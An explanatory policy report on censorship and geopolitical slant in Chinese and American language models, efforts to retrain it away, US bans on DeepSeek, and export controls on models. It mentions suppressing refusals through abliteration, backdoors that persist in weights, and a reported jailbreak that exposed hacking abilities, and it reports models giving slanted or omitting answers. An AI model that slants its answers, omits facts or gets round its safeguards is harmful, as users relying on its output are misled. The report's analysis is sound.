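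Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics in their peer-reviewed study, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages blocked in China, and events censored on social media, and asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10 percent (ChatGLM) and 60 percent (BaiChuan) of the time, and DeepSeek refused about 36 percent of the time. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

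Users can tell that something is missing when a model refuses to answer, but they may not notice when an answer is false. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. BaiChuan refused most often but was among the most accurate of the Chinese models, so an intelligence analyst who ranked the models by refusals alone would have put them in the wrong order.

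Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese models' censorship might come from Chinese training text, different customers or weaker technology. If the training text were responsible, the same model should censor far more in Chinese than in English. Models did censor more in Chinese, but this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Chinese and American models differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions, which is evidence against a general technical weakness. ChatGLM, released before the Chinese rules took effect in August 2023, refused far less than later Chinese models. Pan and Xu stop short of claiming that regulation caused the censorship, and ChatGLM's university origins could also explain why it refused less.

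Some tests queried models through the suppliers' interfaces, where a hosted service may add filters that a downloaded copy lacks. Naseh and co-authors, cited in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, compared hosted and local versions of DeepSeek's R1. They found that its censorship persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it, which means much of the censorship must come from training.

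The censorship follows a predictable pattern. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares how ten models respond to otherwise identical requests about China and about foreign or fictional countries. Chinese models, including open-weight ones, refused more often when the request concerned China. They were especially likely to refuse requests that could mobilise people, including peaceful ones that supported the government. In Chinese, they tended to change the subject instead of refusing. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar move away from refusal in models that interpret images. Evaluations that count only refusals will therefore miss a growing part of the slant.

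In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) distinguish hard censorship, such as a refusal or an error message, from soft censorship, in which the answer omits or plays down something important. They asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models in six languages about political figures and found some censorship in all three groups, mostly tailored to the supplier's home audience.

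### Slant in Western models

Governments outside the Western alliance have their own reasons to distrust foreign models. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to score two policies from 0 to 100, changing only the foreign power said to support them. The policies were a shared digital customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. The table shows the average scores.

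| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, asked to explain its score | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

All three American models rated the same text lower when it was presented as supported by China or Russia. Claude Sonnet did so mainly for the cyber policy, the one closer to a defence ministry's work. DeepSeek made almost no distinction until Chupilkin asked it for a short justification, and then it also gave lower ratings for both countries, including China, where it was developed. Because asking for reasons can change a model's ratings, Chupilkin recommends testing with and without that request.

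Chupilkin grants that a sponsor's identity can matter to whether a policy will work. He objects that the models factor it in unprompted, without showing the reader how much it counts. He ran each combination only ten times, on two mild technical policies, so the exact numbers may not hold for other subjects.

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then rated, in a fresh conversation, how favourable its own descriptions were. American models working in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models working in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. American models also differed from one another, with Google's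 Gemini more favourable to progressive figures and xAI's Grok to advocates of national sovereignty.

Buyl's team refuses to call any of these positions biased, because that would require a neutral position to measure from, and what counts as neutral varies between cultures. A ministry does not need a neutral position either, because it can measure how far a model's answers are from its own government's assessments. An Indian ministry using that measure might give both a Chinese and an American model poor scores.

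Switching between Chinese and American models may do little to change the cultural values in their answers. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two standard surveys of moral and social values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person, reduced this tendency only slightly.

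### Whether retraining removes slant

The difficulty of removing slant depends partly on which stage of training produces it. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared base models with the chat versions that the same companies fine-tuned from them, for seven open-weight families from the United States, France and China. Each model read short accounts of clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and chose which side had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and asked the opposite question to make sure the wording was not driving the result.

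Six of the seven base models were close to neutral, and the seventh, from Z.ai, may already have had some later training. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most. Its base version showed no significant preference, while its chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Fine-tuning moved all three Western companies' models against China and three of the four Chinese companies' models towards it. However, only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China, and with just seven companies the pattern of directions could be due to chance. Bladon and Bent tested only small models, with seven to nine billion weights, and acknowledge that a base model may have preferences that their multiple-choice test does not reveal.

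If this result holds for larger models, a ministry should start from a foreign base model and do its own fine-tuning, because most of the geopolitical slant enters in the supplier's chat version. The sharp rise in the Thomson Reuters project's neutrality score after retraining is consistent with this. The survey results on values do not contradict it. The values that Chinese and American models share probably come from training text they have in common, and fine-tuning on a modest set of examples would leave much of that in place.

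The best-known attempt to remove Chinese censorship is R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity released in February 2025 after retraining R1, a finished chat model. Perplexity's staff listed about 300 subjects that China censors, gathered some 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, and trained the model to answer factually. People and other models then judged whether its answers were evasive on more than 1,000 test examples. Perplexity reported that the censorship was gone and that scores in mathematics and reasoning had barely changed.

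That test could only find censorship on subjects its designers had thought of. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, instead searched automatically for subjects that a model avoids. A smaller version of R1 1776 showed little censorship, but a copy whose weights had been rounded to save memory gave party-line answers again. An army that runs compressed models on field hardware would have to test the compressed copy as well as the original.

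Evidence is mixed on whether distillation passes on a model's biases. CrowdStrike found that a smaller model, built on Meta's Llama and trained on R1's answers, often showed the same coding bias more strongly than R1 itself. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a model distilled from it that said the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in internment-type facilities. As with backdoors, the distilled model may never have been trained on the answers that carried the censorship. *Guided Intelligence*, a report on the website of Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, covers adaptation more broadly and says that developers building on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the official line.

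Removing a model's refusals is easier than correcting the answers it then gives. CAISI notes that anyone who holds the weights can remove refusals, for example by abliteration, which finds the internal activity associated with refusing and suppresses it. This cannot supply facts that the model never learned. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have left some events, especially protests, largely absent from the Chinese text available for training. A model that no longer refuses may therefore give fluent but wrong answers about protests.

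A political questionnaire would also have missed the slant CrowdStrike found, because it appeared in program code. To know whether its retraining worked, a team has to repeat the test on the tasks it will give the model and in every language its staff will use.

### Which military tasks slant affects

Buyl and colleagues expect the choice of model to matter little in technical fields such as engineering. Much military work is similarly technical. A model that extracts part numbers from maintenance manuals or estimates fuel for a convoy rarely has occasion to take a political position, and users can check its answers against the manual or the fuel gauge. Writing software is also technical work, but given CrowdStrike's results, the choice of model matters there unless users take precautions.

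Intelligence summaries are the most exposed, because the model may omit facts and readers usually rely on a summary to avoid reading the originals. Refusals would be a nuisance, but an analyst would notice them and use another tool. Subtle omissions are worse, because a summary of unrest in Xinjiang that drops the arrests reads exactly like a summary of a day without any. Chupilkin's result suggests a similar problem with an American model, which might rate a proposal for a shared cyber warning system lower because China backed it, even when the country using the model is trying to stay on good terms with both powers.

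A model that drafts options for commanders may also favour escalation, a risk that has little to do with loyalty to any state. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan of CSIS tested DeepSeek on more than 400 crisis scenarios modelled on a historical dataset of armed disputes. Its preferences resembled those of models that earlier tests had found prone to escalation. A planner who asks for three courses of action may get three that are all more forceful than a human staff would have offered, and choosing the mildest would not correct for this. Comparing drafts from models built in different countries would expose some national slants, but not a tendency the models share.

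## The United States bars DeepSeek from government systems

Between January 2025 and October 2026, American officials went from blocking DeepSeek's chatbot on office computers to banning the company's weights by law, including copies that run on American machines. Most of their published reasons, however, concern the app and its servers in China.

### From blocked websites to a statute

DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded app in Apple's US App Store on 27 January 2025. The next day the Pentagon's network agency began blocking it, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. The Navy banned its staff from using DeepSeek, citing "potential security and ethical concerns", according to ExecutiveBiz's *Understanding DeepSeek & What It Means for GovCons* (2025). NASA followed within days, and the Commerce Department had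 done so by March. Texas, Virginia and several other states adopted similar rules.

These early measures dealt with DeepSeek's website and app. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened* reports that the Transportation Department at first struggled to block every web address the service used. Even a complete block would not affect a copy of the weights that an agency had downloaded from Hugging Face or rented from an American cloud company.

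Lawmakers' main concern was also data. In February 2025 two members of the House intelligence committee, Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices. Gottheimer claimed to have evidence that the Chinese Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' data, and called the company "a five-alarm national security fire", according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

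Congress passed a binding rule for the armed forces in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1532 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to have "covered artificial intelligence" removed from the department's systems and devices. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, defines this as any AI developed by DeepSeek, including successors, by High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, or by companies that High Flyer funds, supports or owns at least 20 percent of. Because the definition depends on who developed the model, it covers a downloaded copy on an isolated Pentagon server as well as the app. Contractors also may not use covered AI in their work on defence contracts.

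Other Chinese developers face a much weaker rule. For companies based in or controlled by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, the Secretary only had to "consider" guidance that would exclude models he judged a risk to national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a ban on systems from all four countries, but the section automatically bars only the DeepSeek and High Flyer family. A Pentagon office could therefore still use Alibaba's Qwen unless the Secretary issued guidance against it or another rule prohibited it.

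The Secretary can also waive the ban case by case for scientific research, national security testing, military operations and critical missions. This lets the Pentagon keep studying DeepSeek's models, for example to learn what an opponent's software can do. Section 6604 of the act separately requires the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to the legislative tracker Legis1.

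### The orders under the supply-chain act

The government's other tool is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which a council of agencies reviews suppliers that might endanger government technology and consults the intelligence services. The National Law Review explains that the council can then recommend exclusion orders, which stop agencies from buying from a supplier, and removal orders, which make them take its products out of their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether to issue the orders for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies, and all three have now acted against DeepSeek.

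The civilian order took effect long before the public knew about it. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on 24 July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) and most other accounts, although CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to 26 June. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) released the order on 19 October and published the formal notice a day later. Agencies had 60 days after the order was issued to ask for an exception. If it was issued on 24 July, that window closed on 22 September, almost four weeks before the software companies that sell to them could read the order.

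The civilian order has no research waiver like the Pentagon's. An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must propose safeguards and explain why it needs the product, for instance because a critical mission depends on it. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, so it may need an exception to keep testing DeepSeek's models on its own computers.

The orders from the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, and from the Director of National Intelligence are much less informative. They appear as entries in a spreadsheet on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) finds no explanation in either.

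### Which reasons apply to an isolated copy

DHS did publish its reasons. The table sorts them by whether they would still apply if an agency ran downloaded weights on an American network with no outside connection.

| Reason DHS gave | What it concerns | Does it apply to an isolated copy? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek stores users' data in China | Hosted service | No |
| Opening an account reveals personal details and may let DeepSeek track the user's device | Hosted service | No |
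| Prompts could carry sensitive information to China | Hosted service | No |
| Chinese law gives the state broad access to companies' systems | The company and its servers | Not to the agency's data |
| The iPhone app has critical security flaws | App | No |
| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Weights and the files around them | Yes |
| The models may produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content | Weights | Yes |

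The last reason, which comes from the description of the signed order in MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, applies to every language model to some degree. CyberScoop similarly notes that some of Mullin's privacy concerns could also apply to American models.

The malware concern has the weakest support in the order. According to IBTimes UK, DHS backed its warning about the models by citing research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* attributes those findings to the security company NowSecure. Flaws in the app are not evidence of flaws in the weights, which an agency can run with different software. DHS could have cited better evidence from CAISI's hijacking tests and CrowdStrike's findings on insecure code, both of which would hold on an isolated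 network.

In the published accounts of the order, DHS cites Chinese law only to argue that Beijing could obtain American data. But a government that can demand a company's data can probably also pressure the company over how it trains its models. A backdoor or slant added before release would remain in the weights, which would be a reason to refuse even a copy run in isolation.

DHS's interim advice is also better suited to preventing data leaks than to detecting a compromised model. Until agencies remove DeepSeek, DHS encourages them to watch network traffic, keep better logs and control what leaves their systems. These steps would not reveal a subtle error in a summary or program that the model wrote.

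The civilian order exempts national security systems, which include the classified networks where an agency would be most likely to run a model in isolation. The two unexplained orders and the defence act apply to those networks instead. The public record therefore does not show why the United States considers an isolated copy too dangerous for its most sensitive work. Officials may fear backdoors and not want to discuss them. They may also prefer a rule that is easy to enforce, since an inspector can ask who made a model but would have to examine each installation to know whether it is isolated.

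The government uses contracts to limit the risk to its data from American suppliers. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, added terms that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), they forbid contractors to train language models on government data, sell that data to others or use it for advertising. The government can enforce such terms in American courts against a company in California, but it could hardly do so against one in Hangzhou that has to obey Chinese intelligence law.

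### Products "developed using DeepSeek implementations"

The civilian order covers more than DeepSeek's own products. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes its two main clauses. The purchasing clause bars DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products, while the removal clause also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". On a literal reading, an agency could buy a third company's tool under the purchasing clause and have to delete it under the removal clause. Wiley takes the cautious reading and tells contractors to look for and report any product or service created using DeepSeek.

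Neither Wiley nor the news reports define "implementations". The word clearly covers a program that sends questions to DeepSeek's servers or runs its weights on an American cloud. It very probably covers a fine-tuned model too, because most of the information in such a model comes from DeepSeek's pretraining. The ban, which DHS justified partly by the risk of biased answers, would then apply to R1 1776, the version of R1 that Perplexity retrained to remove Chinese censorship.

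Distilled models are harder to classify. If a company trained a model on a million answers from DeepSeek, the model would contain none of DeepSeek's weights, but the company would have used DeepSeek to develop it. On the broadest reading, the phrase could even cover a payroll program if programmers used DeepSeek to help write some of its code.

The government's possible concerns would each justify a ban of different scope. If the concern is data reaching China, the ban only needs to cover products with a live connection to DeepSeek. Backdoors would be a reason to ban fine-tuned copies too, but a weaker reason to ban distilled models, since distillation often fails to pass on a hidden trigger. Slanted or unsafe output would be a reason to ban distilled models as well, because CrowdStrike saw the same coding bias in a Llama model trained on R1's answers.

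Contractors have to act without waiting for a definition. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), they must check SAM.gov for new orders at least every three months, and the same clause binds their subcontractors. If an order might affect a contractor's supply chain, the contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry" and, according to Wiley, report anything it finds within three business days. Under the procurement rules, the inquiry covers only information the contractor already has and does not require an audit.

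How much a technical check can add depends on how the supplier used DeepSeek:

- For an unchanged copy, the contractor can compare the file's checksum with that of DeepSeek's release.
- A fine-tuned copy has a different checksum but normally keeps the original's number of layers and the dimensions of its weights. Fine-tuning changes most of the numbers only slightly, so subtracting DeepSeek's weights should leave small differences. Two models trained separately would not line up in this way.
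- A distilled model leaves no such trace in the weights. The contractor has to rely on the supplier's records of its training data. If the model introduces itself as DeepSeek, that is a hint, but it could have picked up the name from text on the web.
- With a hosted product the contractor cannot see the weights at all, so only the supplier can make these comparisons.

Many suppliers may be using Chinese models. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes CNBC figures on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. Chinese models processed more than 30 percent of the tokens that American companies used there in every week since early February 2026, and as much as 46 percent. The share across the whole economy may be lower, because OpenRouter probably attracts developers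 who shop around on price.

Most of those models come from other companies, which the order does not cover. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. ExecutiveGov lists the six as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The civilian order names only DeepSeek, so it would not cover the model that Thomson Reuters built on Alibaba's weights. If the aim were to keep weights of unknown origin out of government systems, the order would leave a large gap.

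The ban also leaves private companies and individuals free to use DeepSeek. The rule behind these orders binds a company only in its role as a federal contractor or subcontractor, according to the text in the government's online eCFR.

### China's reply

China objected on the day the notice appeared in the Federal Register. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and politicising technology and trade, Zhang reports. The commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and demanded that the United States revoke it. According to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*, the ministry also said the order disregarded understandings between the two countries' leaders, and urged the United States to use the new China-US dialogue on AI. It promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese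 interests but did not name any.

In the reported statements, both ministries attacked Washington's motives, but neither disputed that DeepSeek stores data in China or that Chinese law gives the state access to it. China did not offer to let American inspectors examine DeepSeek's training data, and it did not point out that running downloaded weights would avoid most of the risks DHS had described.

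Ma Jihua, a telecommunications industry analyst quoted by Zhang, argued that anyone can download and run Chinese open models independently, so Washington can keep them out of federal agencies but cannot stop them from spreading. A ministry in another country can still download DeepSeek's models, but it may hesitate if its closest ally has banned them and may ask whether shared systems contain them. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries had blocked DeepSeek's service on their computers by February 2025.

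Ma and other Chinese experts also predicted that the ban would raise costs for American agencies and their contractors. CAISI's price comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro partly supports this, but the extra cost to agencies depends on how much they used DeepSeek, and evidence from 2025 suggests they hardly used it.

### What replaced the excluded models

In 2025 FedScoop asked agencies how often staff had tried to access DeepSeek, and the Department of Agriculture had recorded one attempt since January. A former official said the Treasury's existing purchasing rules would have kept DeepSeek out anyway. The White House technology office had informally asked agencies whether they were using DeepSeek, and a former official recalled that nothing significant came of it. By the time DHS ordered DeepSeek's removal, there was probably little to remove, except perhaps in contractors' products.

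Agencies that wanted a language model could choose from many American ones already available, including some with open weights, which an army can run on an isolated network. Meta had opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024, more than a year before Section 1532 became law, and OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Both companies trained these models for a worldwide market and did not need a ban on DeepSeek to do so.

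In the summer of 2026 more than 250 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a public letter supporting American open weights. The signatories included Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, as well as foreign firms such as France's Mistral and Germany's Siemens. The letter is dated 24 July, the same day as Mullin's order, but the order was not yet public and the letter mentions neither DeepSeek nor China. The signatories ask the government to widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid hasty restrictions on open models, but they do not ask it to train a model.

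Parts of the letter are hard to reconcile with the ban. Its signatories argue that open weights make AI safer because outsiders can examine a model and fix its faults, which is as true of DeepSeek's weights as of Meta's. They defend distillation as a normal technique, but a company that had used it on DeepSeek's answers would violate the ban under a broad reading of "implementations". They also concede that modified versions of released weights are "difficult to trace", a problem for any contractor who has to certify that a product contains nothing from DeepSeek.

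In November 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. The commission wanted to win a race with China and proposed giving private companies long-term contracts. The closest thing to public pretraining is a project at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. In August 2025, four months before the defence act and almost a year before Mullin's order, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the project to build fully open models for scientific research.

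The timing suggests that the ban steered buyers towards existing models. Section 1532 does not fund a replacement, and an exclusion order cannot. Closing the government market to a cheap competitor might still encourage American companies to publish more open models, but the effect would be hard to separate from their other motives, such as winning over developers who now choose Chinese models on price.

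Refusing DeepSeek cost the United States little because American companies had already paid to pretrain their own models. A government without a strong domestic developer that barred foreign weights would have to pay for pretraining itself or accept a weaker model. The Pentagon also used the 2018 act against Anthropic in 2026, so being American did not guarantee a developer's acceptance.

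## Licences and export controls that let a supplier withdraw a model

A ministry that relies on a foreign model can be cut off by the supplier or by the supplier's government. The supplier can forbid certain uses in its licence or terms of service. The supplier's government can order it to stop serving foreigners over the network, or to stop publishing its newest weights. A stored copy of the weights protects the ministry to a different degree in each case.

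### Meta's ban on military use of Llama

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under its own licence. The attached acceptable use policy prohibited military work, warfare, espionage and anything subject to American arms-export rules. If a user breached the policy, and therefore the licence, Meta could terminate the licence and require the user to delete the model. Formally, any defence ministry that built a staff tool on Llama, including the Pentagon, was in breach.

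Meta then lifted the ban for one group of governments at a time. In November 2024 it opened Llama to defence agencies and their contractors in America and its closest intelligence partners, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. India and Brazil were on neither list, so their armies could download the model but could not lawfully use it for the same work as the French army.

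From September 2024, Meta also withheld the licence for its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the European Union.

Meta could rarely enforce these terms against a foreign army, because courts generally decline to hear cases against a state over its military activities. It could more easily enforce them against the army's contractors. A contractor that builds a planning tool for the Indian army, for example, may have offices or customers in the United States, so its lawyers will want to read the terms before work starts. The ban therefore probably restrained careful users in friendly countries more than the Chinese military researchers who allegedly ignored it.

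A ministry can avoid this problem by choosing a model with a permissive licence. OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, and neither licence restricts military use. The Apache licence makes its copyright grant irrevocable. But these terms cover only the release they come with. DeepSeek's original licence for its V3 model forbade military use, and although the company dropped that clause when it moved to the MIT licence in 2025, it could bring the clause back for a later model.

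### Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon

A domestic supplier can restrict its own country's armed forces in much the same way. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, relations broke down in 2026 after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The government responded by putting Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist, due to take effect later in the year. By June the dispute was easing in parts of the administration.

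Anthropic is an American company that trains its models under American jurisdiction, so for the United States they count as domestically pretrained. The Pentagon still had to ask for permission, because Anthropic keeps the weights and sets the terms of use. If the Pentagon had held a copy with a licence for any lawful purpose, Anthropic could have refused future work but could not have limited what the military did with that copy.

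Anthropic's nationality affected how the US government could retaliate. The government could shut the company out of a very large market, whereas a small foreign customer in the same dispute could do little except stop paying. But the blacklist also hurt the government, because it deprived the Pentagon of the models it had wanted to use more freely.

Other governments face the same issue when they pay a private company to train a national model. Unless the contract gives the state the weights and the right to run them for its own purposes, the company can later object to a use, raise its prices or sell itself to a foreign buyer. Some citizens may want the company to keep the power to refuse some uses, especially domestic surveillance, but military planners will see that power as a risk whatever the company's nationality.

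### The American order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI developers on the release of frontier models. Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a binding letter requiring the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. According to Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, public reports trace the letter to an American company that had told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards. The bypass reportedly gave access to hacking skills such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

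Anthropic disputed that this justified a shutdown. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that rival companies' models could find similar minor bugs. It also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited export regulations that let the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

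Mayer Brown considers the department's use of both powers novel. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality, including Canadians and Britons. The letter also treated access over a network as an export, although the department had told companies in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if they did not hand over the technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors doubt the department already has that power.

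The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. Because Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Dean Ball, a former White House official, said people should expect to have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models.

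Americans lost access because Anthropic had no nationality checks, but a ministry in an allied country was a foreign user under the letter. The ministry would have lost the models even if Anthropic had been able to identify every customer's nationality. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, supported the government's action and said it served the security of international partners and allies, among others.

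On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Anthropic announced that the government had approved access for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Those American users got the model back before allied governments did. On the same day another developer said that, at the government's request, it was limiting the first release of its new models to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. Such arrangements can delay a foreign ministry's access even without a licence requirement.

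The suspension of Fable 5 lasted at least two weeks. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations says the controls "were later removed" but gives no date.

The order probably did little immediate damage. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only days earlier, so few ministries could have built it into their work, and the company's other models stayed available. The precedent is more serious. The order concerned a weakness in the model's safeguards and no foreign government had provoked it, so an ally could not have prevented the cut-off by staying on good terms with Washington or honouring its contract.

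The known legal challenge came from Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It asked a court to block the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Governments reacted less directly, and some have since cited the order in support of national programmes.

Lawfare published an argument in July that denying access pushes foreign users towards Chinese open weights. On OpenRouter, these models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise cannot be a reaction to the order, because it began more than a year earlier, and price is an obvious alternative explanation. But the order gave buyers a new reason to prefer weights they could keep.

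### China's draft controls on future weights

Four months later China was considering controls of its own. The government had promoted open models while worrying about what they might make possible. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and the next day President Xi Jinping called on delegates at a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Reuters had reported nine days before the speech that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing overseas access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release.

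On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI. The government has used this catalogue for leverage before, adding algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

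The part that matters most to a foreign ministry would require a licence to export the core technology of a leading model. This includes its weights, intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture and methods for efficient training. A model is covered if it passes any one of three tests:

- Its training used at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least two trillion weights.
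- It ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

No Chinese model would yet reach the computation test's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of that amount. The threshold first appeared in a 2023 American executive order.

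The size test already bites. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above two trillion weights, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The two tests differ so much because many Chinese developers use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. A common approximation for the computation used in training is

FLOP ≈ 6 × (weights active per token) × (training tokens)

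Going by Alibaba's naming convention, its model has 2.4 trillion weights, of which 95 billion are active for each token. To reach 10^26 FLOP, Alibaba would have had to train it on about 175 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Switzerland used for Apertus. A developer could stay under the size threshold by making its model slightly smaller, but Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

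The ranking test gives officials the most discretion. It refers to leaderboards from mainstream testing organisations and large platforms without naming any, and it covers overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency. A cheap, popular model could qualify on usage alone. Because the ranking applies at the time of export, a developer cannot know during training whether its model will need a licence.

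Separate entries cover AI agents and models trained on sensitive Chinese data. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, lists high-performance agents for defence or core government systems among the technologies that companies could not export at all. That ban would probably prevent a Chinese company from selling a specialised military agent to a foreign army, whatever the size of the underlying model.

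How a model reaches its user also matters. The table shows how the draft would treat a model that passes one of the three tests.

| How the foreign user gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| The developer has already published the weights | No control |
| The developer publishes new weights openly | Licence, which the ministry promises to grant almost as soon as the developer applies |
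| The user runs unpublished weights on its own servers | Licence |
| The developer hosts the model in its own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| The user reaches the model through a website, app or programming interface | No control |
| A lightweight version runs on a local device | No control |

The American order blocked access over the network but did not restrict published weights, while China's draft restricts the transfer of weights. A ministry that fears surveillance or sudden cut-offs would rather run a model on its own isolated servers than use it through a Chinese website. Under the draft, the isolated copy would need a licence unless the developer had already released the weights to everyone, but the website would not.

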